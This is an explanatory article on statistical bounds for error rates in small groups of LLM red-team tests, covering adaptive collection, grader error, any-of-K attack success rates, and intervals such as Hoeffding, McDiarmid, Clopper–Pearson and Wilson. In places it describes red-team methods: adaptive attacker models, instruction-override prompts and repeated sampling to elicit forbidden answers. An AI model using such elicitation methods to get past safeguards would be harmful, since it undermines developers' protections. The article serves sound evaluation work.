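# Error-rate guarantees for small groups when red-team tests are collected adaptively

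## Red-team tests, groups and the rate being estimated

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. It began in military war games and later spread to computer security. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it has also become a standard way to examine large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A red team gives the model inputs (prompts) that might draw out an answer its developer forbids, such as help with a crime or a stranger's private details, and records which ones succeed.

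Evaluators often use these records to calculate failure rates for groups of cases, such as English and Swahili prompts, or privacy and fraud. Some groups are small, and a rate based on 40 tests could easily have come out quite different by chance. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a measured rate differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. The usual ones assume that the tests are independent, but red teams tend to look at what failed and try more of it. The way a team chooses its tests therefore affects both what a failure rate describes and how far it can be trusted.

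### Searching for failures

A red team that sampled ordinary conversations at random would mostly find no failures. If one conversation turn in 2,000 goes wrong, a random sample of 1,000 turns has about a 60% chance of containing no failure. Red teams therefore search for failures instead. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets, and 20 of them thought of the work as exploring the space of possible prompts. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", since nobody can go through every combination of words. Practitioners who saw it this way judged their work by how often attacks succeeded, how much of the space the prompts covered and how varied the prompts were. Doing well on these measures doesn't make the prompts resemble ordinary use. One interviewee, who runs red-teaming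 contests, said that nobody can call such a dataset representative, because new exploits keep arriving.

Ten of the 22 practitioners reused published collections of prompts. Others wrote prompts from scratch, and four gathered exchanges between people and models, for instance from contests in which volunteers tried to get round a model's safeguards. One practitioner had a language model write prompts for each risk category, to cover more topics, and added human-written ones because he found them subtler. Another found that a published collection listing more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same ones, and this repetition matters for the statistics.

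OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attacker models that generate prompts, and others that read the target's answers and change their approach over several turns. The collection is adaptive if what worked in one conversation also shapes the next, because the team or its tool is then using earlier results to choose later tests or decide when to stop. A human team also collects adaptively whenever it notices a weak spot and keeps testing it.

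### Tests, groups and graders

A test is one input given to the system, together with a mark showing whether the answer was an error. The grader is the person or model that assigns the mark. A group is a subset of tests defined by a property of the input, such as its language or harm category.

Dividing tests by language and harm category quickly produces small groups. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages and five harm categories. There were 251 prompts that tried to override the model's instructions, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. An estimate for violent crime in a single language therefore rests on at most 100 tests per model.

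The institutes also checked the language model's grading by having people grade the answers again. The two sets of grades differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

Such mistakes shift the observed rate, and more tests do not cure them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the relation as

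$$\text{expected observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true error rate, TPR is the share of true errors that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both err half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the systems come out at 46% and 60%. The arithmetic works if the grader catches 76% of the errors and wrongly flags 16% of the good answers from one system, against 90% and 30% for the other. When true errors are rare, false flags matter most. At a true rate of 1%, a grader that catches every error but also flags 2% of good answers will show about 3%. Any bound computed from the marks is a bound on the rate at which that particular grader marks errors.

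For a running example, suppose a red team has tested one assistant in three languages, taking one answer per input:

| Language group | Tests | Errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| B | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| C | 40 | 4 | 10% |

One more error would raise group C's rate by 2.5 percentage points and group A's by 0.05. The overall rate of 3.4% (76 errors in 2,240 tests) mostly reflects group A, which supplies 89% of the tests.

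### Three rates behind one percentage

Group C's 10% is the exact error rate on those 40 tests. If we use it to estimate anything beyond them, we have to specify which rate we are estimating, and there are three candidates.

Most readers probably have in mind the rate in deployment, which is the chance of an error on an input drawn at random from what users of language C send. Red-team tests are usually a bad guide to this rate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model gave unsafe output in 17.8% of cases on a harassment benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations. For a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations of its harassment policy. The first figure is over 300 times the second, partly because the traffic figure's denominator includes turns on every subject. OpenAI made the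 traffic estimate by replaying old conversations with the new model and labelling the new answers automatically. It calls the method experimental and warns of biases that are sometimes significant.

The fixed group rate is the chance of an error on a random draw from one stated distribution of inputs for the group. The distribution might be a list of 5,000 prompts in language C, each equally likely. In symbols,

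$$p_g = \Pr_{X\sim D_g}(\text{error on } X),$$

with $D_g$ the distribution for group $g$. The deployment rate is the special case in which $D_g$ is real use. For any other choice, the number means only as much as the list behind it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. It also depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol. Comparisons between groups suffer particularly. Chouldechova and colleagues note that evaluators have no principled way to match the difficulty of prompts across risk categories, so one category may get the equivalent of a novice's exam and another a graduate's. Something similar could explain the gap between 3% in group A and 10% in group C, for example if the team had translated only its most successful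 prompts into language C.

The average conditional error rate needs no list at all. For the $i$-th test, let $p_i$ be the chance of an error given everything seen before that test. The target is the average over the $n$ tests actually run:

$$\bar p_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Suppose the first 20 tests in group C each had a 2% chance of failing, the team then noticed a weak spot, and the next 20 each had an 18% chance. The average chance is 10%, which matches the observed rate, but a fresh random draw from the team's original prompts would still have a 2% chance of failing. Statisticians have built intervals for averages like this, which can change with each new test. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes the target as "the running average of the conditional means so far", and the definition of a confidence sequence in *Time-uniform,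 nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) also lets the target change as data arrive.

An average conditional error rate is specific to one search. A second team testing the same assistant would follow different leads and so would be estimating a different rate. A high rate can come from a weak system or a skilful attacker, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a procedure elicits harm 90% of the time from safe and unsafe models alike and so provides no evidence about which kind it tested.

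If the tests are independent draws from $D_g$, every $p_i$ equals $p_g$, so the average conditional error rate equals the fixed group rate. If $D_g$ also matches real use, both equal the deployment rate. When these conditions don't hold, the rates can differ greatly.

### When several tries count as one

Even with the prompts fixed, a different way of counting gives a different target. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates (the share of attack goals that a grader marks as achieved) often measure different quantities under one name. Their main case is repeated sampling. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. Some evaluators take one answer per prompt. Others take many and count the prompt as failed if any answer is bad. If a prompt fails with chance $p$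 on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The study drew 392 answers per prompt for its own method but only one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

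They then ran a version of the experiment themselves on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 prompts, drawing 49 answers per prompt at each of 49 settings of the model's randomness. The one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of failure for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a slight chance on each try becomes a much larger one over 49 tries. In the extreme case where a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If every prompt instead fails a fifth of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is above 99.99%.

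Repeated sampling alone can produce a success rate close to that of a purpose-built attack. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain prompts, using no attack method, and got a success rate of 83%. In a previous study, the best of 17 purpose-built methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

An any-of-$K$ rate is still legitimate, because attackers can retry and a developer may well want to know how a model holds up when they do. OpenAI reports that attacks from a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan succeeded against GPT-6 Astra at an estimated rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure alone does not give the one-attempt rate. If attempts are independent and each scenario's chance of failing stays constant across them, 8.5% over 15 attempts is consistent with an average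 one-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6%, if all scenarios are equally weak, to 8.5%, if a few scenarios always fail and the rest never do. A failure rate should therefore be reported with its $K$, which is one in the running example.

### What a concentration inequality guarantees

Take the fixed group rate $p$ as the target, and let $\hat p$ be the observed rate. A concentration inequality limits the chance that the two lie far apart:

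$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \delta.$$

The half-width $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the estimate to the end of its confidence interval, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. An estimate of 6% with a half-width of four percentage points gives an interval from 2% to 10%. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the team repeated its whole collection many times, no more than about 5% of the resulting intervals would miss $p$. The 95% describes the procedure; any single interval either contains $p$ or does not. The guarantee covers only random sampling error. Grading mistakes and a prompt list that doesn't reflect real use affect $p$ itself, so the interval does not account for them.

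Tests are independent when knowing the results of some would not change the chance of an error on any other. A team can come close to this by drawing all its inputs at random beforehand, from a list much longer than the sample, and giving each one to the system in a fresh session. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out across independent tests, so an error rate from 2,000 tests is usually closer to the true rate than one from 40. If 40 tests all pass or fail together, they provide only as much information as one test. The same reasoning about independent tests extends beyond simple averages to other statistics if each test can change them by only a limited amount, a condition called bounded differences.

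A row showing 4 errors in 40 tests could have come about in several ways. If the team chose the number 40 in advance and drew the tests at random from a fixed list, the 10% estimates the fixed group rate for that list, and the ordinary bounds apply. If it wrote four prompts and reworded each ten times, all four errors may come from a single prompt, and the team has far fewer than 40 independent results. If it found a weak spot halfway through and kept testing there, the 10% estimates the average conditional error rate of its search. The team may also have tested until it found a fourth error. If the errors had come sooner, it could have stopped after 15 tests and reported 27% for the same system and the same list of prompts.

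## Bounding one group's error rate from independent tests

In the simplest case, the team fixed the number of tests for each language in advance and drew them independently from that language's list. We can then use group C's 4 errors in 40 tests to calculate a guaranteed interval for the fixed group rate $p$.

### Hoeffding's inequality

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on sums of independent variables that each stay within a known range. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for a sum $S_n = X_1 + \dots + X_n$ in which each $X_i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$. Writing $E$ for the expected value, for any $t > 0$,

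$$\Pr\left(|S_n - E[S_n]| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

The factor of 2 comes from adding the chance that the sum is too high to the chance that it is too low. An evaluator who only needs to rule out one of these can drop the factor.

For error rates, let $X_i$ be 1 if test $i$ is an error and 0 otherwise. Every range then has length 1, and the sum in the denominator is $n$. The observed rate is $\hat p = S_n/n$, so $\hat p$ misses $p$ by $\varepsilon$ when the count misses its expected value by $n\varepsilon$. Substituting $t = n\varepsilon$ gives

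$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the half-width:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69. The half-width is 3.0 percentage points for group A, 9.6 for group B and 21.5 for group C. Because the half-width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, halving it takes four times as many tests. A half-width of 5 points takes 738 tests, and a half-width of 1 point takes 18,445.

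The formula doesn't use the number of errors, so Group C's half-width of 21.5 points would be the same with 20 errors as with 4. A team can therefore calculate the half-width before running any tests, which helps with planning, but the interval is much wider than necessary when errors are rare.

Hoeffding's inequality does not require every test to have the same chance of an error. If the team picked 40 prompts by hand and ran each once, in separate sessions, the half-width is still 21.5 points, but the interval is now for the average chance of an error on those 40 prompts, not on a longer list. Hoeffding also proved that the same bound holds when prompts are drawn from a finite list without repeats, which makes the tests slightly dependent.

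According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

### McDiarmid's inequality

Colin McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, replaces the sum with any function that has bounded differences. Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, states the condition as follows. Let $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be a number calculated from $n$ tests, and suppose that replacing test $i$ with any other possible test, while leaving the rest alone, changes $f$ by at most $c_i$. If the tests are independent, then for any $t>0$

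$$\Pr\left(f - E[f] \ge t\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right).$$

The same bound holds for falling short by $t$, so the two-sided version again carries a factor of 2.

Let $f$ be the error rate in a group of $n$ tests. Changing one result from a pass to an error raises the rate by $1/n$, so every $c_i$ is $1/n$ and the sum of their squares is $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. The two-sided bound becomes $2e^{-2nt^2}$, the same as Hoeffding's. McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives no improvement for one group's error rate, and an evaluator could cite Hoeffding's instead. McDiarmid's proof is still useful because it shows the one step where independence matters.

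### The proof, one test at a time

Imagine the 40 results of group C in sealed envelopes. The team opens them in order and, after each one, writes down the final error rate it now expects. In symbols, the number written down after $i$ envelopes is

$$Z_i = E\left[f(X_1,\dots,X_n)\mid X_1,\dots,X_i\right].$$

This is the expected rate, $Z_0 = E[f]$, before the first envelope and the observed rate, $Z_n = f$, after the last. The proof has to show that the sum of the steps between them is rarely large.

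The sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Probabilists call this construction a Doob martingale. Suppose the fixed group rate is 10%, so $Z_0$ is 10%. If the first envelope holds an error, the expected final rate rises to $(1 + 39\times 0.1)/40 = 12.25\%$, and if it holds a pass, the expected final rate falls to 9.75%. Weighting the two by their chances of 10% and 90% gives 10% again. Zhao notes in *Concentration of measure* that this construction works even when the variables are dependent, so we have not needed independence yet.

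It comes in when we ask how far one envelope can move the expectation. Fix the first $i-1$ results and compare two possible values for test $i$, call them $a$ and $b$. The two candidate values of $Z_i$ differ by

$$E\left[f(\dots,a,X_{i+1},\dots,X_n)\right] - E\left[f(\dots,b,X_{i+1},\dots,X_n)\right].$$

Each expectation is an average over the possible outcomes of the later tests. **If the tests are independent, changing test $i$ doesn't change the distribution of the later tests.** Both expectations therefore average over the same later outcomes with the same weights. For each set of later outcomes, changing test $i$ changes $f$ by at most $c_i$, so the averages also differ by at most $c_i$. In the example, the two values were 12.25% and 9.75%, which differ by exactly $1/40$.

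*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) identifies the same equality as the one that depends on independence. If an early error led the team to choose different later tests, the two averages would run over different continuations and $c_i$ would no longer limit the gap. Kontorovich and Raginsky (2016), in *Concentration of Measure without Independence*, describe this situation as "much less well understood".

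What remains is bookkeeping. Write $Y_i = Z_i - Z_{i-1}$ for the $i$-th step. Given the past, $Y_i$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length $c_i$. A lemma of Hoeffding's states that any such variable satisfies, for every number $s$,

$$E\left[e^{sY_i}\mid \text{past}\right] \le e^{s^2c_i^2/8}.$$

Applying this to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first, multiplies the bounds together:

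$$E\left[e^{s(Z_n-Z_0)}\right] \le \exp\left(\frac{s^2}{8}\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2\right).$$

Markov's inequality then turns this average into a probability. A quantity that is never negative reaches a level $L$ with probability at most its mean divided by $L$. Taking $L = e^{st}$ with $s>0$,

$$\Pr(Z_n - Z_0 \ge t) \le \exp\left(-st + \frac{s^2}{8}\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2\right).$$

The choice $s = 4t/\sum c_i^2$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and McDiarmid's inequality drops out.

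Textbooks differ on the constant in the exponent. A quicker proof uses only the fact that no step is larger than $c_i$ in either direction, so it allows each step an interval of length $2c_i$ and makes the exponent 4 times smaller. *Tight Bounds for Tusnády's Problem in the Plane* (2026), a paper in pure mathematics, uses the quicker proof because the weaker constant is enough for its argument. That constant is too weak for an evaluator with 40 tests because it doubles the half-width, which for group C would increase from 21.5 points to 43.

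### Statistics that are not averages

McDiarmid's inequality is useful when a red team reports something other than a plain rate, such as coverage. Suppose a team draws 200 times at random, with replacement, from a list of 200 prompts, and wants to know how many prompts it will never try. The expected number is $200(1-1/200)^{200}$, or about 73. Missing one prompt leaves more draws for the others, so this count is not a sum of independent terms. McDiarmid's inequality still applies because changing a single draw changes the count by at most one. Every $c_i$ is therefore 1, and with 95% probability the number of untried prompts is within about 19 of its expected value. Zhao works through the general version, known as the coupon collector's problem.

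Another candidate is the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, which is 7 points in the running example. With the group sizes fixed, changing one test moves the gap by at most 1/40 in group C, 1/200 in group B and 1/2,000 in group A. The squares of these limits, added over all the tests, come to $1/40 + 1/200 + 1/2000 = 0.0305$, of which group C contributes 0.025. The two-sided 95% half-width is 23.7 points. However, the inequality bounds the distance between a statistic and *its own expected value*, so the interval is centered on the expected observed gap, which is larger than the true gap. For example, if all three languages had the same true error rate, the true gap would be zero, but the sample would almost always show some gap by chance.

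McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound for some statistics. One is the $F_1$-score, a common measure of how well a grader finds errors. It combines the share of flagged answers that really are errors with the share of errors that the grader flags. If a sample has one true error and the grader flags only that answer, the score is 1. If that test is replaced with an error the grader misses, the score is 0. Changing one test can therefore change the score by as much as 1, however many tests there are, so McDiarmid's inequality yields a half-width larger than the whole scale. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists the $F_1$-score among the metrics that are not simple averages and uses a Bayesian interval for it instead.

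### When the group's size is left to chance

So far the team has chosen in advance to run 40 tests in language C. If it instead drew 2,240 inputs at random from one mixed pool and sorted them by language afterwards, the number in language C would be random. One draw might include 40, and another 33 or 51.

An evaluator might try to avoid the random denominator by using all 2,240 tests, counting each as 1 if it is in group C *and* wrong, and as 0 otherwise. The average is 4/2,240, or about 0.18%, and Hoeffding's inequality with $n = 2{,}240$ gives a half-width of 2.87 points. Dividing both by the group's share of the tests, 40/2,240 or about 1.79%, converts them to the scale of the group's error rate. The estimate is again 10%, but the half-width is about 161 points, which is useless because an estimate of a rate can't be off by more than 100 points. The half-width would be even larger if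 it accounted for uncertainty in the group's true share of the pool, which this calculation treats as known exactly.

This approach multiplies a group's half-width by $\sqrt{N/n_g}$, where $N$ is the total number of tests and $n_g$ is the number in the group. The half-width grows only from 3.0 to 3.2 points for group A, but from 9.6 to 32 points for group B and by a factor of 7.5 for group C.

Most of this looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Its half-width allows for marks that vary anywhere between 0 and 1, but here 2,200 of the 2,240 marks are certain to be 0. An interval that accounts for how rarely a mark equals 1 would be much tighter. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses binomial probabilities directly, gives 2.7% to 25.6% for group C by the same steps, if the true share is 40/2,240. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the ratio itself does not help, because in the worst case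 the group contains a single test, and changing that test moves the group's rate by 100 percentage points.

The better solution is to condition on membership, which means treating the sorted labels as given and analysing the 40 tests as though the team had planned exactly 40. The half-width is still 21.5 points.

It may look like cheating to treat a random number as fixed, but for independent draws it is legitimate. Think of each draw as happening in two stages: chance first picks a language, then picks an input from that language's list. Once we know which of the 2,240 draws landed in language C, those inputs are still independent draws from $D_C$, each with the same chance $p_C$ of an error. Knowing the labels of the other tests adds nothing. So for any group size $m$ that might have occurred, the interval calculated with $n = m$ misses $p_C$ with probability at most $\delta$. Averaging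 over the possible sizes gives

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \sum_m \Pr(n_C = m)\,\Pr(\text{miss}\mid n_C = m) \le \sum_m \Pr(n_C = m)\,\delta = \delta.$$

If no input at all lands in the group, the evaluator reports the interval from 0% to 100%, which cannot miss.

The same reasoning covers other statistics. *Malliavin structure for conditionally independent random variables* (2024) proves a version of McDiarmid's inequality for variables that are independent once some other random quantity is known, though with a weaker constant that doubles the half-width. *Tight Bounds for Tusnády's Problem in the Plane* proves a version differently, using an extra random element that is independent of the variables. Fixing that element at any value leaves an ordinary function of independent variables, so the ordinary proof applies. The two-stage picture fits this setup if we imagine that every draw generates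 an input in each language and the label only selects which one to use.

Conditioning on the group size works here because the labels depend on the inputs and not on the answers. If the team had kept drawing until language C produced its fourth error, a group size of 40 would carry information about the errors, and the 40 tests would no longer behave like a planned sample. The group must also be defined before anyone looks at the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that a sample average concentrates around its expected value when the function being averaged is fixed in advance, but that this can fail when the analyst picks the function after looking at the sample. For example, an evaluator who assigns a half-English prompt to group C because it produced an error is picking the function after looking at the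 sample.

Conditioning also means that the other 2,200 tests don't help with this interval. Bowyer and colleagues similarly point out that when evaluators split a large benchmark into sub-tasks, the benchmark's total size cannot justify a large-sample approximation for a single sub-task. Each of the three intervals has its own 5% risk of missing its group's true error rate, so a guarantee that all three hold at once requires wider intervals.

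### Intervals that take account of rare errors

Hoeffding's intervals for the three groups, cut off at zero, are 0% to 6.0%, 0% to 15.6% and 0% to 31.5%. All three include zero, but the true rate can't be zero in any group because the assistant has already failed in every language. The intervals are wider than necessary for rates this low because Hoeffding's half-width has to be safe for the worst-case variance. A mark that is 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but is only 0.029 when $p$ is 3%.

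For marks that are either 0 or 1 there is no need for an inequality at all, since the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and a computer can add up its probabilities. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson built an interval this way in 1934. For $k$ errors in $n$ tests, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more errors would have probability $\delta/2$, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

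$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

For group C these limits, which standard software computes in one line of code, are 2.8% and 23.7%. If the true rate were above 23.7%, a sample of 40 would contain four or fewer errors less than 2.5% of the time. The interval extends further above the observed 10% than below it because 10% is close to zero, the lowest possible rate. Its coverage, meaning the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the true rate, is at least $1-\delta$ for every sample size and every true rate.

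A different remedy keeps the form of Hoeffding's inequality but brings in the variance. Bennett's inequality does this when the variance $V$ of a single mark is known. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate exceeds the observed one by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

In practice nobody knows $V$, since it depends on the very rate that the team is trying to estimate. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, showed how to put the sample variance $V_n$ in its place. They bounded how far the sample's standard deviation could fall short of the true one, and combined that with Bennett's inequality. The price is a larger second term:

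$$\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This bound, usually called the empirical Bernstein bound, is one-sided, so a two-sided 95% interval uses $\delta = 0.025$ on each side. The half-widths are then 1.6 points for group A, 10.1 for group B and 40.4 for group C. Group A's is much smaller than Hoeffding's 3.0 points, but group B's is slightly larger than Hoeffding's 9.6, and group C's is nearly double Hoeffding's. The increases come from the second term, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows but contributes 26 points by itself at 40 tests. With an observed rate of 10%, a group needs roughly 480 tests before this bound is tighter than Hoeffding's.

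The next table compares the 95% intervals. Its last column shows the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927 that is popular in AI evaluation.

| Group | Errors / tests | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 2,000 | 0–6.0% | 1.4–4.6% | 2.3–3.8% | 2.3–3.8% |
| B | 12 / 200 | 0–15.6% | 0–16.1% | 3.1–10.2% | 3.5–10.2% |
| C | 4 / 40 | 0–31.5% | 0–50.4% | 2.8–23.7% | 4.0–23.1% |

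Clopper–Pearson gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein bound in every row, but those two apply to more kinds of data. They work for any independent scores between 0 and 1, including the partial scores some graders give, such as 0.3 for a mildly harmful answer. Clopper–Pearson can't handle partial scores because it uses the binomial distribution. The two inequalities also allow each test to have its own expected score, whereas Clopper–Pearson assumes that every test has the same chance of an error.

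### The dispute over Wilson intervals

Instead of these guaranteed methods, many evaluators use the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of large samples approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated evaluations with known true rates. In each run they drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller datasets.

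This method is even less reliable when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 0%. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 40 has a 45% chance of containing no errors, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true rate at least 45% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead because they consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also chose Wilson for pass/fail data with 15 to 100 tests, based on simulations with synthetic data and samples from real benchmark results. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tests. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results and tends to make it too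 narrow.

Their advice is sensible for an evaluator who wants intervals that are about right on average. But a guarantee has to hold whatever the true rate is, and red-team error rates are often very low. In the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, only about one in twenty true rates was below 5%. If the true rate is 0.44%, about 16% of samples of 40 tests contain at least one error, and even one error raises Wilson's lower limit to 0.443%, just above the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only 84% of the time. With one error, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 0.06%, so that interval still covers the true rate.

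In that example, Wilson's interval errs by overstating the failure rate. A cautious developer may not mind, but the error would matter to someone using the lower limit to show that a system fails *at least* that often. The upper limits of the two methods barely differ in the table, so an evaluator loses very little by choosing the method with the guarantee.

### No errors at all

A clean record is common in small groups and easy to over-read. With zero errors the Clopper–Pearson upper limit has a simple formula, because the only way to see no errors is for every test to pass, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta/2$ gives $p_U = 1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$. The 95% upper limits are:

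| Tests, all passed | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0% | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| 200 | 9.6% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 21.5% | 26.2% | 8.8% |

The sample variance is zero in every row, so the empirical Bernstein column is just the second term. At 200 tests, this bound is now well below Hoeffding's but still about three times the Clopper–Pearson limit. At 40 tests, it remains the loosest of the three.

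An evaluator who only wants to claim that the error rate is below some level can put the whole 5% risk on the upper limit, provided they planned to do so before seeing the results. With no errors in $n$ tests, the limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. Forty clean tests therefore rule out rates above 7.2%, and 200 rule out rates above 1.5%. Showing that a group's error rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without an error, or 14,979 if the team uses Hoeffding's inequality.

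When errors are rare and each response is graded right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson interval is the one to use at any sample size. If the grader gives partial scores, an evaluator can compare the half-widths from Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound, but should choose between them before seeing the results. Calculating both and reporting the narrower interval can as much as double the probability that it misses the true error rate.

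## Giving bounds for many groups at once

A team that publishes separate 95% intervals for languages A, B and C has up to a 15% chance of publishing at least one wrong interval, and with 50 groups it could expect two or three wrong ones. It has to widen the intervals to guarantee all of them at once. The methods here assume that the team draws its tests independently and defines its groups before it sees any answers.

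### The union bound

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and statisticians who use it to adjust intervals or tests call it the Bonferroni correction. With $K$ groups, the team calculates each interval with an error allowance of $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$, so that

$$\Pr(\text{at least one miss}) \le \sum_{g=1}^{K}\Pr(\text{miss in group } g) \le K\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} = \delta.$$

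The sum is an upper limit no matter how the misses are related, so the groups can overlap. A Swahili prompt about privacy can count towards both the Swahili and privacy groups. Only the tests within each group need to be independent.

Putting $\delta/K$ into Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of

$$\varepsilon_g = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of tests in group $g$. For three groups at 95% confidence, the half-widths are 3.5 points for group A, 10.9 for group B and 24.5 for group C, each about 14% wider than for one group alone. The same correction works for the Clopper–Pearson interval. It gives 2.2% to 4.0% for group A, 2.7% to 11.3% for group B and 2.0% to 26.9% for group C.

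The half-width grows slowly with the number of groups, which appears only inside a logarithm. The table shows this growth for a group of 40 tests. Its last column gives the Clopper–Pearson upper limit when all 40 tests pass and the team puts the whole allowance on the upper side.

| Number of groups | Hoeffding half-width | Upper limit after 40 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 points | 7.2% |
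| 3 | 24.5 points | 9.7% |
| 50 | 30.8 points | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.4 points | 21.9% |

Crossing ten languages with five harm categories gives 50 groups. Going from one group to 1,000 widens Hoeffding's interval by about 70%, but it triples the upper limit for a group with no observed errors. That limit is roughly $\ln(K/\delta)/n$, so it grows in proportion to the logarithm, while the width of Hoeffding's interval grows with the logarithm's square root.

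When a group has no errors, the exact binomial upper limit is still lower than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein limits even if the allowance is tiny. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on clinical predictions, describes a group of 42 cases with no errors, tested with an allowance of about 0.000037, which is what each statement would get if about 1,350 statements split 5% equally. The upper limit was 21.6% from the binomial distribution, 34.8% from Hoeffding's inequality and 62.0% from the empirical Bernstein bound. With the full 5% allowance, the binomial limit for the same group would have been 6.9%.

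The union bound causes little of this effect when the groups are separate and their tests are independent. It adds the intervals' miss probabilities, so it counts a case twice if two intervals miss. But three independent intervals all hold with 95% probability if each misses 1.70% of the time, and the union bound lowers that only to 1.67%.

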